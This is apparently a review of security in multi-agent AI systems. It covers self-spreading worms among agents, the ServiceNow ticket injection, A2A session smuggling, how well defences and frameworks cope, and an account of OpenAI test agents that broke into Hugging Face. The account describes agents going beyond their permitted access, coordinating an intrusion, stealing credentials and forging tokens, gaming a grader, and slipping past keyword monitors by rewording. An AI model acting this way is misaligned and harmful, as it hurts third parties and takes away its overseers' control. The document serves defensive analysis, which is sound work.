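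In real networks, some agents have many more connections than others. An agent in a busy group channel may reach dozens of others with one post, while an agent that writes only to its owner reaches none. A worm that infects a well-connected agent early will spread faster than expected from the average contact rate, but one that starts among poorly connected agents may never spread beyond them. In the OpenClaw projection, when half the infected agents are cleaned each cycle, the outbreak dies out if each agent contacts one other per cycle but persists if each contacts two.

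Models refuse at different rates, and a model that refuses at first may comply on a later attempt. The OpenClaw worm could try each target up to three times. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised the success rate from 54% on the first attempt to 78%, but for GLM-5 only from 48% to 56%. In a network with a mixture of models, the worm would succeed less often in some parts than in others.

The message can also weaken as it spreads. When the OpenClaw worm travelled by direct message, every model had to write it out again, and the instructions became vaguer and less commanding each time. Those chains averaged 3.0 hops out of a possible five, compared with 4.8 for add-ons, which agents passed along as a fixed file.

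The 35-minute figure therefore illustrates how delay and growth interact, and is not a forecast for a particular company. A forecast would require measuring b on that company's own network.

### What a monitor would have to see

A monitor that checked each message in Microsoft's go-between attack separately would see only one agent asking another about its setup and getting an answer. The relay is easier to catch because each message asks for wallet data, but flagging one copy would not reveal that five other agents had received it. The clearest sign is a sequence in which one agent after another receives a message, reads private data, and writes to an agent it has no reason to contact. In the audit attack, the sign was three new accounts contacting the same agent within seconds about the same subject.

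To see this, a monitor needs the combined records of many agents, including who wrote to whom and which incoming message led to each outgoing one. Microsoft Research recommends this tracing, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, and limits on how many times agents can pass a message on, but it has not published tests of these measures. A limit of two hops would have kept the message from reaching half the agents in the relay, without anyone judging its content. The harness would have to count the hops, because an agent that rewrites a request in its own words has in effect started a new message.

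Rewriting also defeats monitors that search for known text. Hermes Agent, a rival to OpenClaw, scans add-ons with more than 65 rules. It blocked the original worm every time, so Zhang and colleagues reworded the worm until it passed, and the new version completed the full cycle in 57% of trials. The people writing the rules can't easily guess what to look for, either. Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange negotiating ploys, such as a buyer's claim that a mathematical quirk capped its payments. GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 ordinary negotiations with itself, but some of these ploys got it to.

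Tracking private data may work better than inspecting the wording of messages. The medical schedule passed from the target to the go-between to the attacker, and a system that labels private records could detect those transfers however the agents phrased their messages. The label can be lost when an agent summarizes or paraphrases a record, so this method can also miss leaks.

Rapid spread does not prove that a message is malicious. The privacy manifesto passed from agent to agent and changed their behaviour, and a monitor that isolated every widely shared message would have removed the one thing that seemed to help. Slow exchanges can be a problem too. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who didn't own the agents told two of them to keep replying to each other, and they continued for at least nine days. A sensible monitor would treat rapid spread or a prolonged exchange as a reason to look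 closer, and act when either coincides with something harmful, such as a read of private data or a change to an agent's standing instructions.

In the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, which researchers described in 2025, the attacker alters messages between agents without compromising any of them. Each agent's own record looks normal, but the sender's copy of an altered message differs from the recipient's. A monitor that compares the two copies would detect the change, and so would a recipient that checks a cryptographic signature. Signatures would not have stopped the worms, because the infected agents themselves sent the malicious messages.

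All of this assumes that someone has the records. Microsoft could trace a message from end to end because it ran the whole platform. But OpenClaw agents belong to thousands of owners and can use more than 50 messaging services, so an owner who finds the worm in one agent may not be able to tell where it came from or whom to warn.

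## Attacks on commercial agent systems, and checks on identity and authority

Signatures would also have failed against two attacks that security companies demonstrated on commercial technology in late 2025, because no agent in either attack pretended to be another. The first attack used Now Assist, a set of AI agents that ServiceNow sells to businesses. The second used Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different companies send each other tasks.

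The companies behind the demonstrations sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. AppOmni (2025) announced a monitoring product for Now Assist on 19 November, the same month the press covered its attack. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, and its report lists several of the company's products as protection. Neither company gives a success rate, but both describe their attacks in enough detail to show what went wrong.

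### A support ticket that recruits a second agent

Companies use ServiceNow's software to track IT problems and other internal requests. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, set up two agents that come with Now Assist. One reads support tickets and summarises them, and the other can read, create and update records. Only an administrator could use the agents.

Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy in the description of another ticket, which the user had no right to see, before carrying on. If the agent could not do this itself, he instructed it to look for others that could.

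The attack worked when the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket. Now Assist has one background component that delegates tasks and another that searches for a suitable agent. Together, they turned the attacker's text into a task for an agent with the right tools. The confidential description appeared in the attacker's ticket, where the attacker, an ordinary user, could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. With more complex prompts, Costello also got agents to give a user the administrator role and, on a system that could send email, to email records out.

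Three defaults made the recruitment possible. Both language models that ServiceNow offered supported agent discovery, which lets one agent find another. Now Assist put agents deployed in the same place into one team, and it marked each newly published agent as discoverable. Costello found that customers often didn't realise their agents were grouped. The attack also needed tools that ran without a person's approval. Administrators can require approval by setting those tools to supervised mode.

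Unless a company configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction. In this attack that person was the administrator, so the first agent had administrator privileges even though the attacker had low ones. The agent it recruited had more useful tools but no greater privileges. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is therefore slightly misleading when it describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. The distinction affects which defences would help.

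ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni reports no other change, so customers have to protect themselves through their own settings.

### Extra exchanges in an Agent2Agent session

Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* explains that in A2A, a client agent acts for the user and sends requests to remote agents, which may belong to other organisations. Each remote agent publishes an agent card describing its skills and how to reach it. A session can include many messages, and both agents can remember the earlier ones. This lets a remote agent ask a clarifying question before it answers, but a malicious one can use the exchange to insert instructions. Unit 42 calls this attack agent session smuggling.

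Its researchers built a financial assistant as the client and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent. The user asked to see an investment portfolio and profile, then asked for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant.

In the first demonstration, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually giving away the user's conversation history, its own system instructions and details of its tools. The attack takes up every row of the financial assistant's log between the request for news (row 10) and the finished briefing (row 28).

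In the second attack, the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements" that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's knowledge. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew about the share-buying tool from public information or the first attack. The user still received the briefing both times. The researchers could see the extra messages in a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the final answer.

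The attacker in the ServiceNow case had to write the whole instruction in advance. A remote agent running on a language model can adapt each question to the previous answer, which makes the attack harder to recognise by looking for fixed wording.

The financial assistant trusted the research assistant to send only messages that served the news request. Unit 42 attributes this to agents' built-in trust in their collaborators, although the experiments described earlier suggest that a general readiness to do plausible work may explain as much. No single setting played the role that discovery defaults did in the ServiceNow attack. This attack relied on the financial assistant's design, which let it keep answering questions and buy shares without asking the user.

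Unit 42 found no vulnerability in A2A itself and argues that any protocol with memory of earlier messages would carry the same risk. It reports no response from A2A's maintainers and no change to the protocol. It had not seen criminals use the technique. The attacker must first get a client to connect to a malicious agent, which is less likely in a system where one administrator controls every agent.

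### What a signature proves

Neither company published tests of the defences it recommends, so readers have to infer their likely effect from the steps of each attack. The most common recommendation is to verify agents' identities.

Unit 42 warns that an attacker can give a malicious agent almost the same name and skills as a legitimate one. A cryptographic signature on the agent card would expose such an impostor, because the client can check who issued the card and whether anyone has altered it. But the owner of a malicious research assistant can sign its card under their real identity, and an attacker who takes over a legitimate agent also gets its valid card. Unit 42 acknowledges that signing does not prevent the takeover of a trusted agent.

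The card can also be part of the attack. A researcher at the security company LevelBlue wrote a card to persuade a client to choose his agent for every task, so that the agent would receive all the user's data. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes instructions hidden in a card, which can steer the client because its software gives the model the card's text. Keysight sells security testing products, so it too has a commercial interest. A signature on either card would prove only that the attacker wrote it.

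Authentication can cover every message an agent sends, as well as its card. Each message carries proof of its sender, and a number that works only once can stop an attacker from replaying an old message. These measures would defeat someone who alters messages on their way between agents, but they would not have stopped the A2A or ServiceNow attacks, because every sender was genuine. In the A2A demonstrations, the smuggled questions came from the research assistant itself, in a session that the client had opened. In the ServiceNow attack, both agents were ServiceNow's own, and a properly logged-in user filed the ticket.

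Signatures are still useful after an attack because they leave a record of which agent sent each message and make later tampering detectable. NIST's work on agents includes non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot credibly deny having made a request. A signed record would help an investigator trace the share purchase back to the research assistant, but only after the purchase had gone through.

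### Permission for one task

A short-lived permission expires after a few minutes or when a task ends. It addresses the second question about trust, whether the sender is entitled to make the request. Limiting the permission to one task matters more here than the expiry, which would have done little on its own because both attacks took place while the user's real task was still running.

If the administrator's request had created permission only to read and categorise the attacker's ticket, the record agent could not have opened the confidential ticket, whatever instructions it received. A broader permission to read tickets would have allowed the attack. The software would also need to set the limits before any model read the ticket, because otherwise the attacker's text could influence which permissions the agent requested.

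The same approach would have blocked the share purchase, since a news briefing doesn't require a trading tool. It would have done less to prevent the leak, because the conversation history and instructions were already in the financial assistant's input, and the assistant disclosed them by writing a reply. To protect them, a developer could hand the news request to a separate agent that has no access to the portfolio or the earlier conversation.

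Limits are also less useful when the user's task is broader. If the user had asked the assistant to research a company and buy ten shares on good news, the permission would have to include the purchase. The research assistant could then get the shares bought just by lying about the news.

AppOmni suggests a simpler restriction, putting agents in separate teams by task. If the agent that reads tickets cannot find the agent that changes records, the attacker's text cannot make the first agent recruit the second. This does not require software to judge whether a request is reasonable. AppOmni notes that an attacker could still misuse whatever tools remain within the team.

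### Carrying the user's authority down the chain

Another proposal is to have every agent in a chain act with the rights of the person who started the task, not its own. An employee then can't use a powerful agent to reach files they couldn't open directly. This addresses a common form of the confused deputy problem.

Now Assist already worked this way by default, and the attack depended on it. The administrator's authority passed correctly from one agent to the next, and the record agent used it to open the confidential ticket. If the attacker had started the agents, the attacker's access limits would have applied and the request should have failed. The attacker got around those limits by waiting for someone with more access to start the agents.

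The proposal would not have helped in the A2A demonstrations either. The user was entitled to see the conversation history and to buy shares with the account. Proof that the user had authorised the financial assistant would have been genuine, but the user had not asked for those actions.

To stop the ServiceNow attack, the platform would have to consider whose text influenced a request as well as who started the task, as in the principle that David C passes on. If the agent had been limited to the ticket author's rights, it could not have opened the confidential ticket. But it also could not have used restricted records to solve the author's problem, which support staff sometimes want it to do.

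### Confirmation outside the conversation

Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, provided the approval goes through a channel the model cannot influence. The software running the agent pauses and either shows a request in a fixed part of the application or sends a notification to the user's phone. If the agent's model wrote the request, the attacker could get it to describe the share purchase as a routine step in preparing the briefing.

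A plain notice that the assistant is about to buy ten shares would surprise someone who had asked for news. The ServiceNow attack is harder to spot. In supervised mode, the administrator might see a request to update a ticket, which is the record agent's normal work. To recognise the problem, they would need to know that the new text comes from a confidential ticket and that the author of the ticket being updated will be able to read it.

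Approval screens often leave out such details. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a review by Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), gives the example of an approval labelled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a company's live database. It also warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Some systems carry out an action if nobody responds in time, so an attacker could submit a request on a Friday evening and wait for the time limit to pass.

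The A2A leak might not trigger an approval request, because the financial assistant was only answering questions. To require approval, the system would have to treat sending a user's conversation history to another organisation as a sensitive action in itself.

Unit 42 also proposes an automatic content check called context grounding. The client records the purpose of the user's request and ends the session if the remote agent's messages drift too far from it. AppOmni recommends comparing an agent's original task with the tools it uses. Either check should detect a share purchase during a request for news. A question about which companies the user has invested in is harder to flag, since a helpful research assistant might ask it too.

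The table summarises the likely effect of each defence.

| Defence | Question about trust | ServiceNow ticket | A2A data leak | A2A share purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed agent card | Who is the sender? | No effect | Exposes impostors only | Exposes impostors only |
| Authenticated messages | Who is the sender? | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived permission for one task | Is the sender entitled to ask? | Stops it if limited to one ticket | Little effect | Stops it |
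| User's authority carried down the chain | Is the sender entitled to ask? | No effect, as already in place | No effect | No effect |
| Confirmation in a separate channel | Is the request sound? | Stops it if the source of the text is visible | Works only if disclosure needs approval | Probably stops it |

Narrow permissions look like the best place to start, because they don't rely on anyone noticing the attack. The system can then require confirmation for the few permitted actions that would do serious damage.

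### How well security frameworks cover these risks

Companies often use published frameworks to choose defences, but many of these frameworks predate systems of cooperating agents. Nguyen and his co-authors wrote their paper in response to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in January 2026. They scored 16 frameworks against 193 risks in nine categories, two of which are trust exploitation and timing and monitoring.

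They began by compiling an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. They then used a generative AI model to identify threats in it and explain how each one differed from the risks of a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The team organised the results into the 193 main risks and scored each framework from 1 to 3 on every one. They were still surveying the literature on the individual threats when the paper appeared.

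The trust exploitation category includes agents that persuade more privileged agents to take harmful actions, messages that copy themselves, and forged labels about which agent produced a result. In one example, an attacker controls both the agent that makes a recommendation and the agent meant to check it, much like the fake auditors on Microsoft's platform.

Timing and monitoring covers gaps in what agents record and delays in making sense of those records. In the paper's hypothetical example, which uses invented figures, a mortgage application passes through four agents, each with its own log database. An investigator would need four and a half hours to reconstruct the decision, compared with half an hour if the logs were linked. Anyone trying to trace a request through Now Assist's background components would face a similar problem.

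OWASP's guidance for agents had the highest overall coverage score, at 65.3%. The worst-covered categories were non-determinism (agents may act differently each time), which averaged 1.231 out of 3 across all the frameworks, and data leakage, which averaged 1.340. The categories for trust exploitation and for timing and monitoring were therefore covered somewhat better on average, though not necessarily well.

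| Framework | Trust between agents | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP's agent guidance | Strong on securing messages, moderate on proving where they came from | Includes monitoring of agents' behaviour |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | Gaps on agents manipulating each other and on worms | Requires continuous checks for changes in behaviour |
| NIST's generative AI profile | No controls for verifying chains of trust | No design for monitoring running systems |
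| US Government Accountability Office's framework | No specific technical controls | Requires monitoring and traceability but does not say how |

The Defense Department's guide to AI cybersecurity risk, another of the frameworks, scored highest on attacks against the infrastructure that agents share. But it relies on administrators to set access rules explicitly, and doesn't address authority that emerges from a conversation between agents. That gap would matter in the ServiceNow attack, where a sentence in a ticket led one agent to assign work to another.

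Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework covers a majority of any category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's overall score of 65.3%. The percentage may be the average score divided by the maximum of 3. If so, OWASP averaged about 1.96, just below the paper's expected minimum of 2, and a framework with no relevant content would still score 1, or 33%. The scores also measure only what a document mentions, not whether its advice works. Since an AI model proposed the risks and the paper mentions only one person reviewing them, the list is more useful for finding risks a company has overlooked than for ranking frameworks precisely.

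### OWASP's list and NIST's plans

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The ServiceNow attack fits two entries, because malicious text changed an agent's goal (ASI01) and the agents misused authority inherited from the administrator (ASI03). The A2A attack is closest to ASI07, insecure communication between agents.

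ASI07 fits session smuggling better in some summaries of the list than in others. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the entry as covering unauthenticated or unprotected messages. A company could fix those problems with signatures and encryption and still be open to session smuggling. A guide from Palo Alto Networks adds a lack of "semantic validation", or checking whether the content of a message makes sense. Of these checks, the smuggled questions would fail only semantic validation.

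OWASP's earlier guide to multi-agent systems had a similar gap. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) points out that the guide covered deception by impostors and compromised agents, but not by agents that misreport while acting within their proper roles. OWASP (2025) says in its announcement of the new list that the risks are not theoretical, and it names real incidents for several entries. For ASI07, it mentions forged messages that misdirected whole groups of agents but doesn't name a case.

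NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published the concept paper on identity mentioned earlier, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST also launched a wider programme on standards for agents on 17 February, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Comments on agent security were due by 9 March and comments on identity by 2 April.

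The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them, opened an online resource hub, and begun accepting feedback on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. As of October 2026, it was still planning a project to demonstrate how agents can identify themselves, prove their identity and receive permissions. One of the concept paper's authors was due to present the plan in November. The center usually builds example systems from commercial products, so companies would get a design they could copy but would not be required to follow.

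The talk description in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) lists identification, authentication and authorization as the subjects of the demonstration. It does not list prompt injection, although the concept paper also included questions about it. A demonstration limited to those three subjects could show companies how to issue permissions narrow enough to block the share purchase, but it would not show how an agent should judge a question from a properly identified partner.

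## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

An agent can at least use a signed identity to check who is writing to it. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing exchanged messages through a channel where any of them could post under any name. In July, hundreds of them used the channel to organise a break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI had intended them to work separately.

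The two main accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own agents. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### A note in a software store

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses. Most of these agents were not allowed to contact each other, and many were not allowed to use the internet. They sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a store of software packages it hosted itself, and gave many of them the same login credential.

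On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a line of the agent's reasoning in which it rated its chances as poor. The next day, other agents exploring Artifactory found notes like this and began to write their own. The shared credential already let all of them read and write files there, so they did not have to break in. It also made them hard to tell apart, because many agents used the same login.

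By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly with information from the notes. A month later, agents taking a security test gave themselves administrator rights over the store and shared commands, results and credentials there. Their traffic grew so heavy that Artifactory failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the notes, and removed the shared credential from new work. The people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the security tests resumed on 7 July.

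### From a request for help to a break-in

The main test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

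On 8 July, agents discovered that they could leave messages again, this time in folder names. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and a warning spread on the board that a correct flag might not be enough, because the grader would also check how the agent had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, but the agents spent days looking for ways to mislead it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

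On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data, including credentials for the company's production systems. Those credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. Another agent reproduced the method, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single software container to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

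About 700 agents took part in the intrusion. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

At each stage, agents built on things that other agents had found.

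| What one agent posted or left behind | How others used it |
| --- | --- |
| A way into a testing application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal (9 July) | Agents used the application as a base for attacking Hugging Face |
| 14 Hugging Face user credentials (10 July) | Agents used them to get their first foothold on the platform |
| Credentials for Hugging Face's production systems (11 July) | One agent obtained cloud storage credentials with them, and another read protected rows of a dataset |
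| Output from compromised servers (11 July) | An agent that never entered those servers read the results |
| A key for signing Artifactory's access tokens (13 July) | Agents running on a different model made themselves administrators six days later |

No one authorized to grant access to Hugging Face had granted it to any of these agents, yet each stolen credential worked for every agent that read it, including agents that were bad at finding credentials themselves. METR judges that the agents together reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but it cannot say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

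### What the outside investigators could see

The METR and Redwood team spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. Their review did not cover the training runs in May, the events of 19 July or OpenAI's handling of the incident. The main source for those is OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how they are presented. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on OpenAI.

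For most of the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search, and the team traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the action that produced them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore based on fairly complete records.

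The explanations of why the agents acted as they did are weaker. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the team.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that it lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its text. It also acknowledges that some of its judgement calls in drafting were affected by an awareness that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, though it stands by the conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent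 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. METR reports only that the instructions told each agent to use the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach.

### Why agents acted on each other's messages

OpenAI blames the incident on a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept going for a long time, and messages from peers that "caused those models to deviate from their goal". Agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In OpenAI's example, an agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover those systems and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

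Unlike the agents in the web page attack, many of these agents could see that they were joining an attack. They often wrote in their reasoning that the work was outside their task, and one gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

The agents' stated reasons suggest that a strong tendency to follow peers was not the main explanation for that figure. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several for each agent. It found that 97 were interested in the grader, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had a direct assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail. If the sorting is right,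 most agents already had a reason to take the opportunity they learned about from the board. That fits the malware experiments, where readiness to do plausible work explained more than special trust did.

Still, some agents did take orders. One, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], had the same task as the agent that started the main board and inherited that agent's notes. Nobody had put it in charge, but it handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, such as posting "HOLD" to make others wait or "VETO" to stop a plan, but these worked unevenly. For example, one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

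Agents also asked each other to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. One agent that had promised to run such an experiment wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had already lost its chance of passing and that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though METR did not confirm this. Self-interest explains such cases poorly, even if many of the volunteers had already given up on their own tasks.

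METR describes one agent that noticed another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity in its reasoning, and refused to take part. Others among the 533 also stayed out, but METR doesn't give their reasons, so it's unclear how many objected.

Agents could also hold each other back. One that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, and first asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. However, it had raised an ethical question during a break-in with other agents rather than a human. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look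 for one.

### Whether an attacker could have used the board

No outsider planned the intrusion, and neither account mentions one planting a message. Most of the agents ran on the same model, had similar tasks and were trying to beat the same test, so the messages they accepted were usually sincere and often useful. Their readiness to act on those messages does not show how often they would have obeyed a hostile one. Microsoft Research's tests are better evidence on that point because the researchers planted hostile messages, though in much smaller groups of agents.

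The incident shows that a hostile message would have met few obstacles. One agent wrote, "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone." On 13 July, an agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an action it had not intended. Someone doing this on purpose could have given false orders in a coordinator's name.

The agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature proved only that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name.

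Agents were sometimes good at rejecting false claims. One agent predicted from very little data that the test machines were about to restart, and told others to prepare. The restart did not come, and the others quickly dismissed the theory. Another agent later made a similar forecast and persuaded several agents to speed up their plans before it proved wrong. An attacker's lie would only need to be believed long enough to change what other agents did.

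A researcher could measure the danger properly by planting false messages on a copy of the board and counting the agents that act on them. Researchers outside OpenAI can't do this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

### A trusted name and a leftover key

In two other episodes, software rather than an agent trusted the wrong thing. Both happened inside OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI treats them as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

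In the first, which began on 9 July, an agent tampered with a container image, a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run. Machines fetch these images from a store by name. Agents had prepared their own image, and this agent got Artifactory to store it under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, a security test related to ExploitGym. Any machine that asked for the trusted image could then have received the agents' version and run it automatically. The agent did this so that the target in its own test might run the image, which would let the agent control the target and complete the task.

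OpenAI confirmed that the substitution in the store had worked, but found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran the image. The weakness was that a familiar name served as proof of an image's contents. As with the fake invoice, the request would have been normal even though the contents were wrong. The machines could have rejected the image if they had checked it against a fingerprint from its original publisher.

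The second episode began on 13 July, when agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign access tokens. With it, they could issue themselves working administrator tokens. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found the stolen key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the store that anyone could read. They made a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it.

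The earlier agents only had to leave the material where others would look. They had not asked the later agents to do anything, and many had stopped running days before. The token was technically valid because it was signed with the key, and Artifactory could not detect that the key was stolen. Shutting down the first agents would not have removed this danger unless OpenAI also replaced the key and cleared out the files.

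Agents went much further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. They took control of the machine running Artifactory, gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Impossible tasks, long runs and training

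OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably unsolvable, since ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

The simplest explanation is that agents with no legitimate way to succeed looked for another way. Part of the gap may instead reflect which agents were still running when the board appeared. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so the remaining agents were disproportionately stuck ones.

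Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Again, this may be partly because an agent that runs longer has more chances to come across the board. The explanation doesn't change the risk for anyone deciding how long to let an agent work on a hopeless task.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training, which rewards a model for completing tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. This kind of probing increased during one of the research model's training runs.

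The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same during that training run, but more serious ones, such as those that shared data, became much more common. OpenAI believes that the models were generalising from other training that gave them an approved tool for working together. The research model had also trained while the first message board was in use, so some of its instances may have learned from the board. This account is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI's own review of its records, and METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

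The test conditions probably mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions from Codex, its coding product, which tell agents to stay within bounds. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Such a large drop is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that changing one instruction could make an agent far less compliant. But OpenAI has a commercial reason to show that its products are safer than its test agents, and METR did not check the result.

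## How the Hugging Face intrusion was detected, and which warnings did not stop it

OpenAI's security staff had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when an alert on 27 June led them to the right test, but they let the test continue. Hugging Face later discovered the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. The two companies took another week to realise that they were investigating the same incident.

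| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | – |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, which they let continue | – |
| 4–7 July | An outage reveals that agents control a server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | – |
| 11–13 July | No alert on record | Security tools produce separate signals; Hugging Face connects them and cuts the agents off |
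| 16–17 July | Asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about its own systems leads staff to stop the test | – |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |

The OpenAI column depends on the company's own account. METR (2026) did not review OpenAI's investigation process, and OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike as its own adviser to validate key findings.

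### Warnings at OpenAI before the break-in

Around 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The board stayed open, and OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told or what it decided. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June, and that model could read the messages earlier agents had left. If the model learned to use such boards during training, as OpenAI suspects, the best time to close this one was late May, before that training began.

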